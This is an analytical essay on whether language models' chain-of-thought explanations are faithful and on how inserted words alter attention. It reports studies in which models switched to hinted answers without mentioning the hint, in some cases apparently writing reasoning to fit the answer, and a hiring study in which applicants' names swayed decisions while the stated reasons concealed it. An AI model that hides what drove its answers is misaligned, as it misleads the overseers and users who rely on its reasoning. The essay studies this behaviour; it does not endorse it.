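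Researchers also disagree about what it establishes when a hint changes a model's answer but the model doesn't mention the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes this unmentioned change from the stronger claim that the model picked the answer first and wrote the reasoning to fit. The hint test shows only the unmentioned change. To support the stronger claim, researchers would need to find out whether the reasoning contributed to the answer, which is a question about direct and indirect effects.

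### Swapping the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, investigated this by exchanging one piece of reasoning for another. A model first wrote reasoning c for a question x and gave its answer. The researchers then added a hint pointing to a different option, chosen at random, which gave a hinted question x′ and new reasoning c′. Since the reasoning is text, they could pair either version of the question with either version of the reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are:

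- Direct: the average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c), which adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning
- Indirect: the average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c), which leaves the hint out but uses the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it

There were three kinds of hint. One attributed the suggested answer to a Stanford professor. Another gave the answer in XML metadata, a machine-readable label attached to the question. The third put black squares next to the correct options in some worked examples and next to the suggested option in the question itself.

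The main experiments tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the usual test flagged at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every combination of model, hint and question set. With the metadata and black-square hints, it flagged nearly all cases. For two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the lowest rate was about 65%.

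Reasoning that never mentioned the hint still carried some of the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three smaller models on all three question sets. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the sets, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on two.

The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model can adopt it and then make up a justification, whereas the squares are subtler and influence the reasoning itself. This is plausible, but part of the contrast may come from the kinds of question on which each hint succeeded. On the largest set, metadata changed 2,282 of Gemma's 2,376 answers, while the squares changed only 69.

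Qwen-3-32B, which the researchers ran in reasoning mode, behaved differently. With metadata, its indirect effects were negative on both question sets they tried. When they paired the question without the hint with the reasoning the model had written after seeing the hint, the hinted answer was less likely than with the original reasoning. The researchers suggest that the new reasoning may have worked against the hint. The model could still choose the hinted answer if the direct effect was strong enough, or if the new reasoning supported that answer only when the hint was also present.

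The two published effects don't include this last possibility, which is the same kind of remainder as the 0.20 in the suit example. So we can't use them to calculate what share of the full change either route explains.

I would also like to know how much of the indirect effect comes from the final line of the reasoning.

Several of the paper's examples end by stating the answer, as in "So, the answer is: A) Yes." If the researchers left such lines in the text they moved, the model may have copied the conclusion without following the argument.

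The automatic judge that decided whether reasoning acknowledged the hint was weak. The researchers labelled 100 cases by hand, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 80. But it caught only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. These rates imply that 16 of the 100 cases contained a real acknowledgement and that the judge reported 14, of which 5 were real. The missed and false acknowledgements nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of unmentioned hints is more trustworthy than the label on any one case.

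As a check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint. In one test they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in the other they made the model unlearn individual steps, each time checking whether the answer changed. The overall pattern held. They didn't repeat the swapping experiment, but it seems to have excluded reasoning with hint words from the start, since they dropped one pairing of model and question set because no reasoning without those words was available.

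The judge's errors matter more for another of their arguments. They sampled many pieces of reasoning per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma with the professor hint, the chance was nearly 90% at k = 16. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, meaning that the model mentions the hint in some accounts but not in others.

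However, this chance rises with k for any event that sometimes happens. If each sample had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time. The judge also wrongly reported an acknowledgement in about 11% of the cases that had none, and errors at that rate could produce a similar figure on their own. The curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat in most of the smaller models, so the judge can't have made this error equally often for every hint. But the rise for the professor hint is still weak evidence of incompleteness.

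### How the influence builds up

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, ran an experiment that helps address the worry about copied conclusions. They gave questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a professor's hint toward a wrong answer, and chose 40 on which the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one piece of the model's reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its first sentence after the same question without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

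The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they included more sentences. If the model had only been copying the conclusion, the rate should have jumped at the end. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the reasoning they collected, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

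Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used this method to compare a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. They examined 20 pieces of reasoning for each, none of which mentioned the added text. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the reasoning with the made-up claim, and 72% of the way through with the bare assertion. They did not compare these with reasoning from questions without added text, so part of the later rise may reflect models' ordinary tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

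The assertion changed answers more often than the made-up claim did in all three models tested, but the models left it unmentioned in 73% to 93% of final responses, compared with 10% to 54% for the claim. Atanasova and colleagues found a similar gap between random words and words the editor had chosen to fit the new answer.

None of these studies measures redirected attention. If a model uses a hint's content to write different reasoning, the effect counts as indirect because it passes through that reasoning. The studies do show that an explanation can omit an edit but contain text through which the edit changed the answer. Atanasova and colleagues raised the same possibility, but for attention rather than written reasoning.

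### What an explanation owes the reader

If an edit changes an answer by making the model rely on something else in the input, should a faithful explanation name the edit or what the model then relied on?

Atanasova and colleagues chose the inserted words because the model's answer depended on them. Zaman and Srivastava think an explanation can omit such words and still be faithful. They argue that any readable account of a model's computation must compress that computation, and that the hint test prioritizes one influence over all others. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires that the information that determines the answer pass through the written reasoning, and that the reasoning not omit important information from the prompt.

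A hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues makes a good case for naming the edit. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a computing job, and changed only the name and email address on each résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Models' reasoning in such experiments almost never mentions either. It gives reasons such as that the candidate is overqualified, and the name affected how often different reasons appeared. On average, the reasons accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. (Here confounding is a legitimate worry. The researchers assigned the names, but they estimated this percentage from reasons that the model had produced itself, so something else could have influenced both the reasons and the decisions.)

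The explanation "overqualified" may correctly describe what the model relied on, but it would not tell a rejected candidate that the model might have judged the same career differently under another name. Pearl quotes a court ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The explanation hides the answer to that question, even if every reason in it is genuine.

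One of Zaman and Srivastava's examples makes a stronger case for naming what the model relied on. A model was asked which elements are to the right of the zigzag line in the periodic table. It first placed the metals there, which is wrong. When black squares marked another option, it wrote that the elements to the right are nonmetals and chose "nonmetals and gases", without mentioning the squares in its reasoning.

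A student who wants to know why the answer is right needs the fact about nonmetals. The explanation "because that option had black squares next to it" would pass the hint test but teach the student nothing. If the squares led the model to recall the correct fact, and that fact then determined its answer, an explanation that cites the fact gives the student the reason they need. An examiner who wants to know whether the model can answer without help would still need to know about the squares.

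This defence works only if the model used the reason it gave. In another of their examples, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. The model first answered "closed", correctly, but after a metadata hint it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and therefore "open". If the hint determined the answer directly and the model added the wordplay afterwards, the explanation fails by either standard. We can't determine from the average effects whether this happened in a particular case.

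Requiring an explanation to mention the inserted text is easier to justify for hints than for adjectives. A hint is not part of the problem, and most readers would want to know if it had decided the answer. But "blue" is an ordinary part of the sentence about the suit, and the model isn't given the version without it, so only the experimenter knows which word is new. The answer may depend just as much on "black" and "suit". An explanation that mentions the black suit but omits "blue" is incomplete, but it doesn't hide an improper influence.

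## What an added word does to the attention calculation

An added word can change an attention head's output in only three ways. The head may take in the added word's own value, it may give the old words different weights, or the old words' values may have changed. For a single head, simple algebra separates these effects exactly. In a network with many layers the effects mix, so it is hard to tell whether the prediction flipped because the model used the added word's content or because its attention shifted.

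### The change in one head's output

Take one head at the position of an old word. Let αⱼ be the weight it gives to old word j, and vⱼ that word's value. A prime marks the same quantity after the insertion, and k runs over the inserted words. The output was Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ and becomes Σₖ α′ₖv′ₖ + Σⱼ α′ⱼv′ⱼ. Subtracting the old output from the new one and rearranging gives:

change = Σₖ α′ₖv′ₖ + Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ α′ⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

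- The first sum is the inserted words' values, each multiplied by the weight it receives. This is content use at this head.
- The second is the old words' original values, multiplied by the change in their weights. Redirected attention appears here.
- The third is the change in the old words' values, multiplied by their new weights. It is usually there because an old word took something in from the inserted word in an earlier layer, as when the vector at "suit" comes to represent a blue suit.

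We could also have multiplied the changes in weights by the new values, and the changes in values by the old weights. The total would be the same, but the second and third sums would differ from the ones above whenever an old word's weight and value both change. In the suit example, the direct effect depended on the starting point for the same reason.

### Why the old words shrink together

In the softmax, let Z be the total of the old words' exponentiated scores, and E the total for the inserted ones. If the old words' queries, keys and positions stay fixed, their scores do too, and the insertion only adds E to the denominator:

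α′ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (Z + E) = αⱼ × Z / (Z + E) = αⱼ(1 − w)

Here w = E / (Z + E) is the share of attention that the inserted words receive. Every old word loses the same fraction of its weight, which is called dilution. The ratio between two old words' weights is exp(sⱼ) / exp(sₘ), which doesn't depend on E. If "black" had three times as much weight as "tie" before the insertion, it still does afterwards, however much attention the inserted words receive.

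Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a prefix, a set of vectors placed before a text and trained to steer a model, does not change the relative attention weights within the text. They confirmed this in the first layer of a LLaMA model. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already derived the formula for the head's new output, which is (1 − w) times its old output plus the added vectors' weighted values, where w is the share of attention on the added vectors. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that some versions of attention include an extra term in the denominator that belongs to no word. In these models, an added word reduces the other words' weights less because the denominator is larger to begin with, but the ratios between those weights still do not change.

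Petrov and colleagues also demonstrated this limit with a tiny transformer, with one layer and one head, that they trained to sort ten digits in ascending order. It sorted them correctly 91% of the time, and its head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. When the researchers retrained all the model's weights to sort in descending order, accuracy reached 85%. When they trained only a single added vector, accuracy stayed at 0%, because no added vector could make the head attend to the largest digits first.

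But an insertion can change a model's answer completely without changing these ratios. The researchers trained another one-layer model, with four heads, on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, and the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. Adding a single vector trained for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The heads already attended in the ways all four tasks required, and the vector's value pushed their combined output towards one of the answers. This is close to pure content use, though the model was a toy and the insertion was a trained vector instead of a word.

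The equal-shrinking result also lets us divide the second sum into dilution and redirected attention. Let o be the old output and βⱼ = α′ⱼ / (1 − w), which is old word j's share of the attention that the old words still receive. Then:

Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ = −w·o + (1 − w) Σⱼ (βⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ

The term −w·o is dilution. The rest is redirected attention, and it is zero if the old words keep their relative weights.

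### Three ways to flip the same label

Suppose a head attends to two original words, A and B. Their exponentiated scores are 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A's value is +1 and B's is −1, which makes the output 0.5. The model changes its label if the output falls below 0.3. Inserting a word C might change the label in any of three ways.

| | Weights of A, B and C | Output | Due to C's value | Due to dilution | Due to redirection |
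|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 0.75, 0.25, none | 0.50 | – | – | – |
| C is empty | 0.375, 0.125, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| C redirects | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| C has content | 0.375, 0.125, 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |

The empty word has an exponentiated score of 4 and a value of 0, so it takes half the attention and adds nothing, which halves the output. The redirecting word gets negligible weight at this head, but its effect in an earlier layer has swapped the scores of A and B. The word with content also has an exponentiated score of 4, but its value is −1, and that value accounts for two-thirds of the change in output.

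All three insertions flip the label, and the counterfactual test would treat them identically. An explanation that named only B would fail in every case, even though B dominates the output after the redirection. The empty word flips the label by weakening the evidence for the old one. A still has three times the weight of B, and C adds no content, so an explanation has no new reason to report.

Whether dilution can flip a label depends on the threshold. If the label changed only below 0, the empty word would not flip it, because shrinking a positive number can't make it negative. The other two words still would, although the word with content would need both its value and the dilution to do so. In a real model, the threshold depends on everything else that feeds into the prediction. Dilution at one head matters most when that head raises the score of an answer that other parts of the network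 lower.

None of these cases uses the third sum. Suppose C gets no weight at this head, but an earlier layer added some of C's content to A and changed A's value from +1 to 0. The output is then 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, the same as for the word with content. You can't tell from the head's output alone whether C's content arrived directly or through A.

### Words with nothing to contribute

A vector of zeros still affects attention, and *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (Gong, 2026) shows why. A key of zeros gives a score of zero with any query, and e to the power of zero is 1. The denominator therefore grows from Z to Z + 1, and every old weight is multiplied by Z / (Z + 1). In the example with A and B, Z is 4, so a zero vector would take a fifth of the attention and lower the output from 0.5 to 0.4. A query of zeros gives every word the same score, so the head returns the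 plain average of their values.

Gong proposes to fix this by multiplying each token's term in the calculation by a number that is zero for a zero vector and close to 1 for most others. This change alone did not keep inserted zero vectors at zero. In a small two-layer network that processed tables of data, zero vectors inserted at the input grew into ordinary non-zero vectors with entries as large as 7.98, and the largest entry was practically the same with ordinary and modified attention. The vectors grew because other parts of the network added position information and learned constants to every token, including the empty ones. When Gong modified those parts as well, the inserted vectors stayed at exactly zero. An inserted token that starts out empty is therefore unlikely to remain empty in an ordinary transformer, and in later layers it can contribute values like any other token.

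*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which inserted random vectors with roughly the same average and spread as a model's own vocabulary but no learned meaning. Placing them before the prompt raised a small Qwen mathematics model's accuracy from 34.4% to 61.6% on a set of competition problems, in a set-up where the prompt's format did not suit the model. It lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 85.8% to 76.3% on school-level problems. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, since random vectors also have random values. The results show that a change after an insertion is weak evidence that the model used the insertion's meaning.

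The same paper derives a formula for the share of attention that added tokens take. With L added tokens and n old ones, it is:

w = L / (L + n·e^g)

The gap g is defined so that e^g is the average exponentiated score of the old tokens divided by that of the added ones. If one word is added to a text of 20 tokens and its exponentiated score equals the old tokens' average, it receives 1/21 of the attention, or about 5%. If its exponentiated score is ten times that average, it receives a third.

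In *From Noise to Diversity*, the model wrote long solutions to mathematics problems, and the random vectors' share of attention fell as the text grew. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that inserting meaningless tokens lowered average attention to the rest of the prompt, mainly by reducing the highest peaks. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion would produce this pattern, because the largest weights would fall by the largest amounts.

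### Long inputs

If one word dilutes attention a little, thousands of words should dilute it a lot. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that they must. Let δ be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, and n the number of tokens it attends to. With the standard softmax, every weight α satisfies:

e^(−δ) / n ≤ α ≤ e^δ / n

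If δ stays within a fixed limit while n grows, every weight must approach zero. Such a limit provably exists in any transformer that has a finite vocabulary and consists of standard attention and feed-forward layers. The result applies to every head that attends to the whole input. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) extends it from softmax to any normalisation that does not account for the number of tokens, and *SEMA* (2025) proves a version for another broad class of attention mechanisms.

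How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average δ of 5.69 in the smaller one. In a head with that value, no token can receive more than about 7.4% of the attention (296/4,000). But the most selective head in the same model had a δ of 14.78, which puts the formula's upper limit far above 100%, so that head could still have concentrated on a single word.

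*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) shows that replacing one symbol in an input of length n changes the whole network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n, unless the replaced symbol is the last one. This lemma doesn't directly cover insertions, and the constant depends on the model and may be large. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposes to remedy the limitation by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of n. For a score s, this turns e^s into n^s, so a word with a high enough score can outweigh all the others even in a very long text.

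These theorems give some reason to expect that a single inserted word will rarely flip a prediction about a long document. They have almost no bearing on the counterfactual test, where the inputs are usually a sentence or two. For a text of 20 tokens and a δ of 5.69, the upper limit on an attention weight is about 15. Since a weight can't exceed 1 anyway, one added word could still take nearly all of a head's attention. Dispersion also makes all the weights small, which doesn't explain why the model's prediction would change from A to B.

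### How an earlier layer makes redirection possible

An inserted word can change the original words' attention weights relative to each other only by changing the query, the keys or the positions. In the first layer, an original word's vector contains only the word and perhaps its position, so an insertion can change the vector only by moving the word. After that, information travels between tokens only through attention. If a head in a later layer shifts its attention among the original words, and position isn't responsible, some token must have attended to the inserted word in an earlier layer.

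Petrov and colleagues worked out how this happens in a simplified network of two attention layers, without the other components of a transformer. Let tᵢ be the first layer's original output for old word i, aᵢ the weight that word i gives to the added word in that layer, and μ the added word's value. Write m(x, y) for the score that a query made from x gives to a key made from y. Without the insertion, the second-layer score would be m(tᵢ, tⱼ). With it, the score becomes:

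s′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)·m(tᵢ, tⱼ) + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)·m(μ, tⱼ) + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ·m(tᵢ, μ) + aᵢaⱼ·m(μ, μ)

The term with m(μ, tⱼ) is the most relevant to our question. Word i has taken in some of the added word's value, so its query now partly reflects that value, and any old word that matches the value gets a higher score. Inserting "blue" could draw attention to "black" in this way, because a token that has absorbed "blue" may produce a query that matches colour words. The term with m(tᵢ, μ) works through the keys instead, raising the scores of old words that have absorbed the added word.

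Even an empty word can redirect attention in this network, because diluting attention in the first layer can change the old words' relative weights in the second. If μ is zero, only the first term remains, but it is smaller than the original score. Suppose two old words had second-layer scores of 2 and 1, which gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If every old word gave half its first-layer attention to the empty word, both scores would fall to a quarter of their size, 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights would become 0.56 and 0.44. Real transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which may undo some of this effect, and they also carry each token's previous vector forward alongside the output of attention.

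An inserted word can therefore change both where the model attends and what information it uses. In the route from "blue" to "black", the model uses the content of "blue" to compute where to attend. That content may then reach the prediction itself, or it may only steer attention towards "black".

In deeper layers, the first sum in the decomposition also becomes harder to attribute to particular words, because the value at "blue" may already contain information from "suit" or "black". Petrov and colleagues limit their claims partly for this reason. In a model that reads from left to right, the text can affect a prompt placed after it but not one placed before it, so their results may not hold for a prompt added at the end.

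Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute how far the equal-shrinking result applies to large models. They trained a prefix for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, removed the prefix's share from the attention weights in the final layer, and rescaled the rest. The pattern over the real words had changed considerably. This is compatible with the proof by Petrov and colleagues, which shows only that relative weights stay fixed within a layer whose inputs haven't changed. But Wang and colleagues are right that the proof is a poor guide to the later layers of a deep model. Their heatmaps show only two example texts, and a trained prefix adds new vectors in every layer, so we can't infer how often one ordinary word has the same effect.

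### Models that read both ways and models that read leftwards

In a model that reads both ways, such as BERT or the encoder of T5, an added word may change the queries, keys and values of all the old words from the second layer onwards. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out that any change to the vectors entering a layer also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. All three sums can then contribute at every position.

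In a GPT-style model, the words before the insertion keep their original vectors, so their keys and values stay the same. The insertion can still redirect attention, because the model makes its prediction at the last token, which comes after the insertion. In the suit example, "black" is in the premise and "blue" comes later, in the hypothesis. "Blue" can't alter the key or value of "black", but it can change the query of a later token, which may then give "black" more weight. In T5, the encoder could also change the vector at "black" itself, for example by marking it as the colour that conflicts with the hypothesis.

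This makes the routes easier to separate in left-to-right models. For words before the insertion, the third sum is zero, so any change in what they contribute to a head must come from their attention weights. The later the insertion comes in the input, the more this helps. In the story about Jordan, "secretly" comes right after the name, so nearly all the remaining words can take in information from it.

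### How an insertion moves the other words

An inserted word also shifts the positions of the words after it. This can change the relative attention weights of the original words even if no token attends to the new one. The effect depends on how the model represents positions, which Li (2026) reviews in *Position Encoding in Transformers*.

The original transformer and BERT add a vector for each word's absolute position to the word's own vector. If we insert a token at position 5, the word that was there moves to position 6 and gets that position's vector instead, which may change its query, key and value. The third sum can then be nonzero in the first layer, even though no content has passed from the inserted word. Gong excludes such cases from the definition of an inert insertion, because renumbering changes the old tokens' information even if the new token does nothing.

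Many later models represent the distance between two tokens instead. Inserting a word increases the distance between words on opposite sides of it, but not between words on the same side. Adding "blue" to "A tall person in a suit" moves "suit" one step further from both "tall" and "person", but leaves the distance between "tall" and "person" unchanged.

T5 adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the distance between the two words. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives the rule for T5's encoder. Each head has 32 such numbers, divided between words to the left and words to the right. Each distance up to 7 has its own number, while longer distances share numbers, for example one for 8 to 11 and another for 12 to 15. An insertion that moves two words from 9 to 10 tokens apart therefore doesn't change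 this part of the score, but one that moves them from 3 to 4 apart, or from 11 to 12, can. Suppose the learned number falls from 1.0 to 0.5 when the distance grows from 3 to 4. The more distant word's weight then falls by about 39% relative to words on the near side of the insertion, because e^−0.5 is about 0.61.

ALiBi, another method, subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows in proportion to distance, as *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) explains. An insertion so lowers the scores of all the words beyond it by the same amount. Those words lose weight relative to nearer words but keep their weights relative to each other.

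Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), used in Llama models, are less predictable. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of that. When the model multiplies a query by a key, the result depends on their positions only through the difference between them. The model usually doesn't rotate values, so a shift in position changes the attention weights first and affects values only through later layers.

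Li stresses that scores under RoPE don't have to fall steadily with distance. If a query and key match perfectly in the fastest pair before rotation, that pair's contribution to the score is proportional to the cosine of the distance. Moving the query and key from 3 to 4 tokens apart raises the cosine from −0.99 to −0.65, while moving them from 6 to 7 lowers it from 0.96 to 0.75. The other pairs turn more slowly and usually change less, so the effect on the whole score may be small, and its direction depends on the head and the words.

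Position is therefore the only cause of redirected attention that doesn't require the model to process the inserted word. In the first layer, the shift depends only on where the insertion goes and how many tokens it contains, so two words with different meanings but the same number of tokens move the old words by the same amount when inserted at the same place.

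## How insertions differ from deletions

Every insertion is a deletion in reverse. If we add "blue" to "A tall person in a suit" and then remove it, we compare the same two texts twice. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), a study of tokens that distort measurements of sentence similarity, describes deletion as the inverse of addition. A model that always gives its most probable answer will change its answer on both edits or on neither, and any attention weights that change in one direction change back in the other. This is a problem for Atanasova and colleagues' guess that shifts of focus are rarer when researchers insert words than when they delete them.

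So any difference between insertions and deletions has to come from the texts researchers start with, the words they choose to edit, or the explanations they check, rather than from the operations themselves.

### The natural text and the explanation

In an insertion test, a person wrote the shorter text and the researchers' program produced the longer one. In a deletion test it is the other way round.

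We can only expect a model to mention the edited word in its explanation when the input contains that word. An inserted word is in the input when the model explains its new answer, but a deleted word is there only when the model explains its original answer. It would be quite unusual for a model to justify its new answer by citing the word's absence, for example by writing "because nobody mentioned a blue suit".

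On one reading, this makes the guess true by definition. An inserted word can itself be the reason for the new answer, whereas after a deletion the new answer can depend only on the words that remain, or perhaps on a noticeable gap.

But this reading makes deletions look worse than they are. Suppose a model labels a film review positive if its score is above zero, and that "excellent" adds 2 to the score while "slow" subtracts 1. Deleting "excellent" flips the label to negative. "Slow" now decides the label, but it still subtracts 1, so the model hasn't changed how it uses that word. The more interesting question is how often an edit also changes the contributions of the words it leaves in place.

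### Answering from what remains

Deletions arguably shift attention more than insertions do. If the other words' scores stay the same, deleting a word reverses the dilution that inserting it would cause. But researchers tend to delete words they think are important and insert words like "ardently". Deleting a word that held 75% of a head's attention makes the other weights four times as large, while inserting one that takes 5% shrinks them by a twentieth.

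Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how little text a model may need to keep its answer. They repeatedly removed words that seemed unimportant, stopping before the prediction changed. On average, this left 2.3 words of questions about a passage, 2.3 words of questions about an image, and 1.5 words of hypotheses in natural language inference. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

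People could not do this. On the shortened versions, their score on questions about passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The models must have been using the passage, the image or a stray word in ways people would not.

In one of their examples, the model's reliance shifted between words. They measured each word's importance by leaving it out and recording how far the model's confidence fell. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step. The researchers then removed only the least important word, and at the third step "advertisement" was the least important.

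This is the sort of change Atanasova and colleagues had in mind, but it is limited evidence for their guess. Feng and colleagues' procedure never flips a prediction, their models were not transformers, and they did not report how often a word's importance changed this sharply. Restoring the missing word also moves "advertisement" from least to most important, so the insertion shifts the model's reliance as much as the deletion did.

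Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence, since training had not taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average final length of the shortened questions about passages rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on complete questions did not fall. The final length rose much less for the other two tasks. How many words can be removed before a model's prediction changes therefore depends partly on its training.

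### Inputs unlike the training data

A deletion can also flip a prediction because the damaged input is unlike anything in the model's training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separated this effect from the loss of information in an experiment on photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged images still contained enough information to recover about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points.

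The new classifiers are different models, so their success doesn't show what the original one was doing. Hooker and colleagues also built a benchmark on this idea by removing the pixels that an explanation method marks as important. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the benchmark has a bias related to how blurry the importance maps are. Neither fault weakens the result above much, because the researchers chose the pixels at random and used no importance map.

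Hooker and colleagues also note that inputs are often redundant. If two features carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy, even if the original model relied on it. For example, a model may still classify a review containing both "excellent" and "superb" as positive after "excellent" is deleted, because "superb" carries the same information.

Deleting words is usually less drastic than replacing 90% of a picture. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested text directly, training BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on natural language inference and film review sentiment. They then chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and removed them using five methods. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

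Cutting tokens out of the text was up to 4.72 percentage points worse than leaving them in place and blocking attention to them. Replacing their vectors with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using BERT's mask token, a placeholder BERT learned to fill in during its original training. But when Hase and colleagues included shortened texts in the training data, accuracy on them improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods nearly disappeared.

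This training also changed which words appeared to matter. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the researchers tried removing random groups of words and picked the group whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for models trained on shortened texts. Much of the words' apparent importance to the ordinary models may therefore have been a reaction to unfamiliar text.

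Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that removing the words caused these changes, because the researcher removed them and the prediction changed. But they worry that a model's response to unfamiliar text depends on accidents, such as the random numbers it started training with. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and we replace each word with a mask. The model now gives the same prediction for every input, and nothing in its training data determined that prediction.

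A deletion may therefore flip a prediction by removing content, by shifting the model to another sensible cue, or by leaving a broken sentence to which the model reacts arbitrarily. In the last case, no description of the remaining words would explain the answer very well.

### Why insertions are not safe either

An insertion leaves every original word in place, so the model can still base its prediction on the same words as before. This is the best argument for the guess, but the model may stop using those words after the insertion.

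An inserted word competes with the others for attention and changes the length of the text and the positions of later words. It can also create a new relation, as "blue" did with "black". Deleting "blue" removes that relation. A deletion can also create a new relation, for example by removing "not", but removing an adjective seldom does.

Deleting an adjective or adverb may disrupt a sentence less than inserting one. Removing an adjective usually leaves a good sentence, whereas adding a random adverb can produce an odd one, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes". Siegel and colleagues filtered out most of their random insertions for this reason. If unfamiliar text causes shifts of focus, the random insertions in the original test should cause more of them than deletions of similar words would.

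The way the test selects insertions makes this worse. For each input, Atanasova and colleagues tried up to 16 random words and counted it if any of them changed the prediction, which happened for 34% to 52% of inputs. If all 16 tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need only a 3% to 5% chance of causing a flip to produce these totals:

1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁶ ≈ 0.34 and 1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁶ ≈ 0.52

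Some inputs are presumably easier to flip than others, which would make the average chance of a flip somewhat higher, but most random insertions probably still leave the prediction unchanged. The test keeps only the insertions that change it, so redirected attention could be rare among insertions in general but common among those that cause flips. The same is true of deletions if researchers search for those that change the answer.

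### Replacing a word with a placeholder

Researchers can replace a word with a marker instead of deleting it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked chat models to list the words they needed to do a task. They then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and gave the text back to the model in a new session. They preferred this to deletion because deletion can leave ungrammatical text unlike the training data. The prompt told the model that the text might contain redacted words and allowed it to answer "unknown", which was the correct answer if the listed words really were necessary.

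For our purposes, the extra answer may matter more than the marker. The models in Feng and colleagues' experiments had to choose an answer however little text remained, so they had to base it on something else. A model that can answer "unknown" doesn't have to. (It may still do so. The largest Llama 2 model passed this test reliably on only two of the four tasks.)

Madsen and colleagues argue that the markers caused no problems. They compared a version of the test in which a program inserted the markers with one in which the model wrote the redacted text itself, and got similar results. They reasoned that text the model had written must be familiar to it. This is weak evidence, because both versions contain the same markers, which could have disturbed the model equally.

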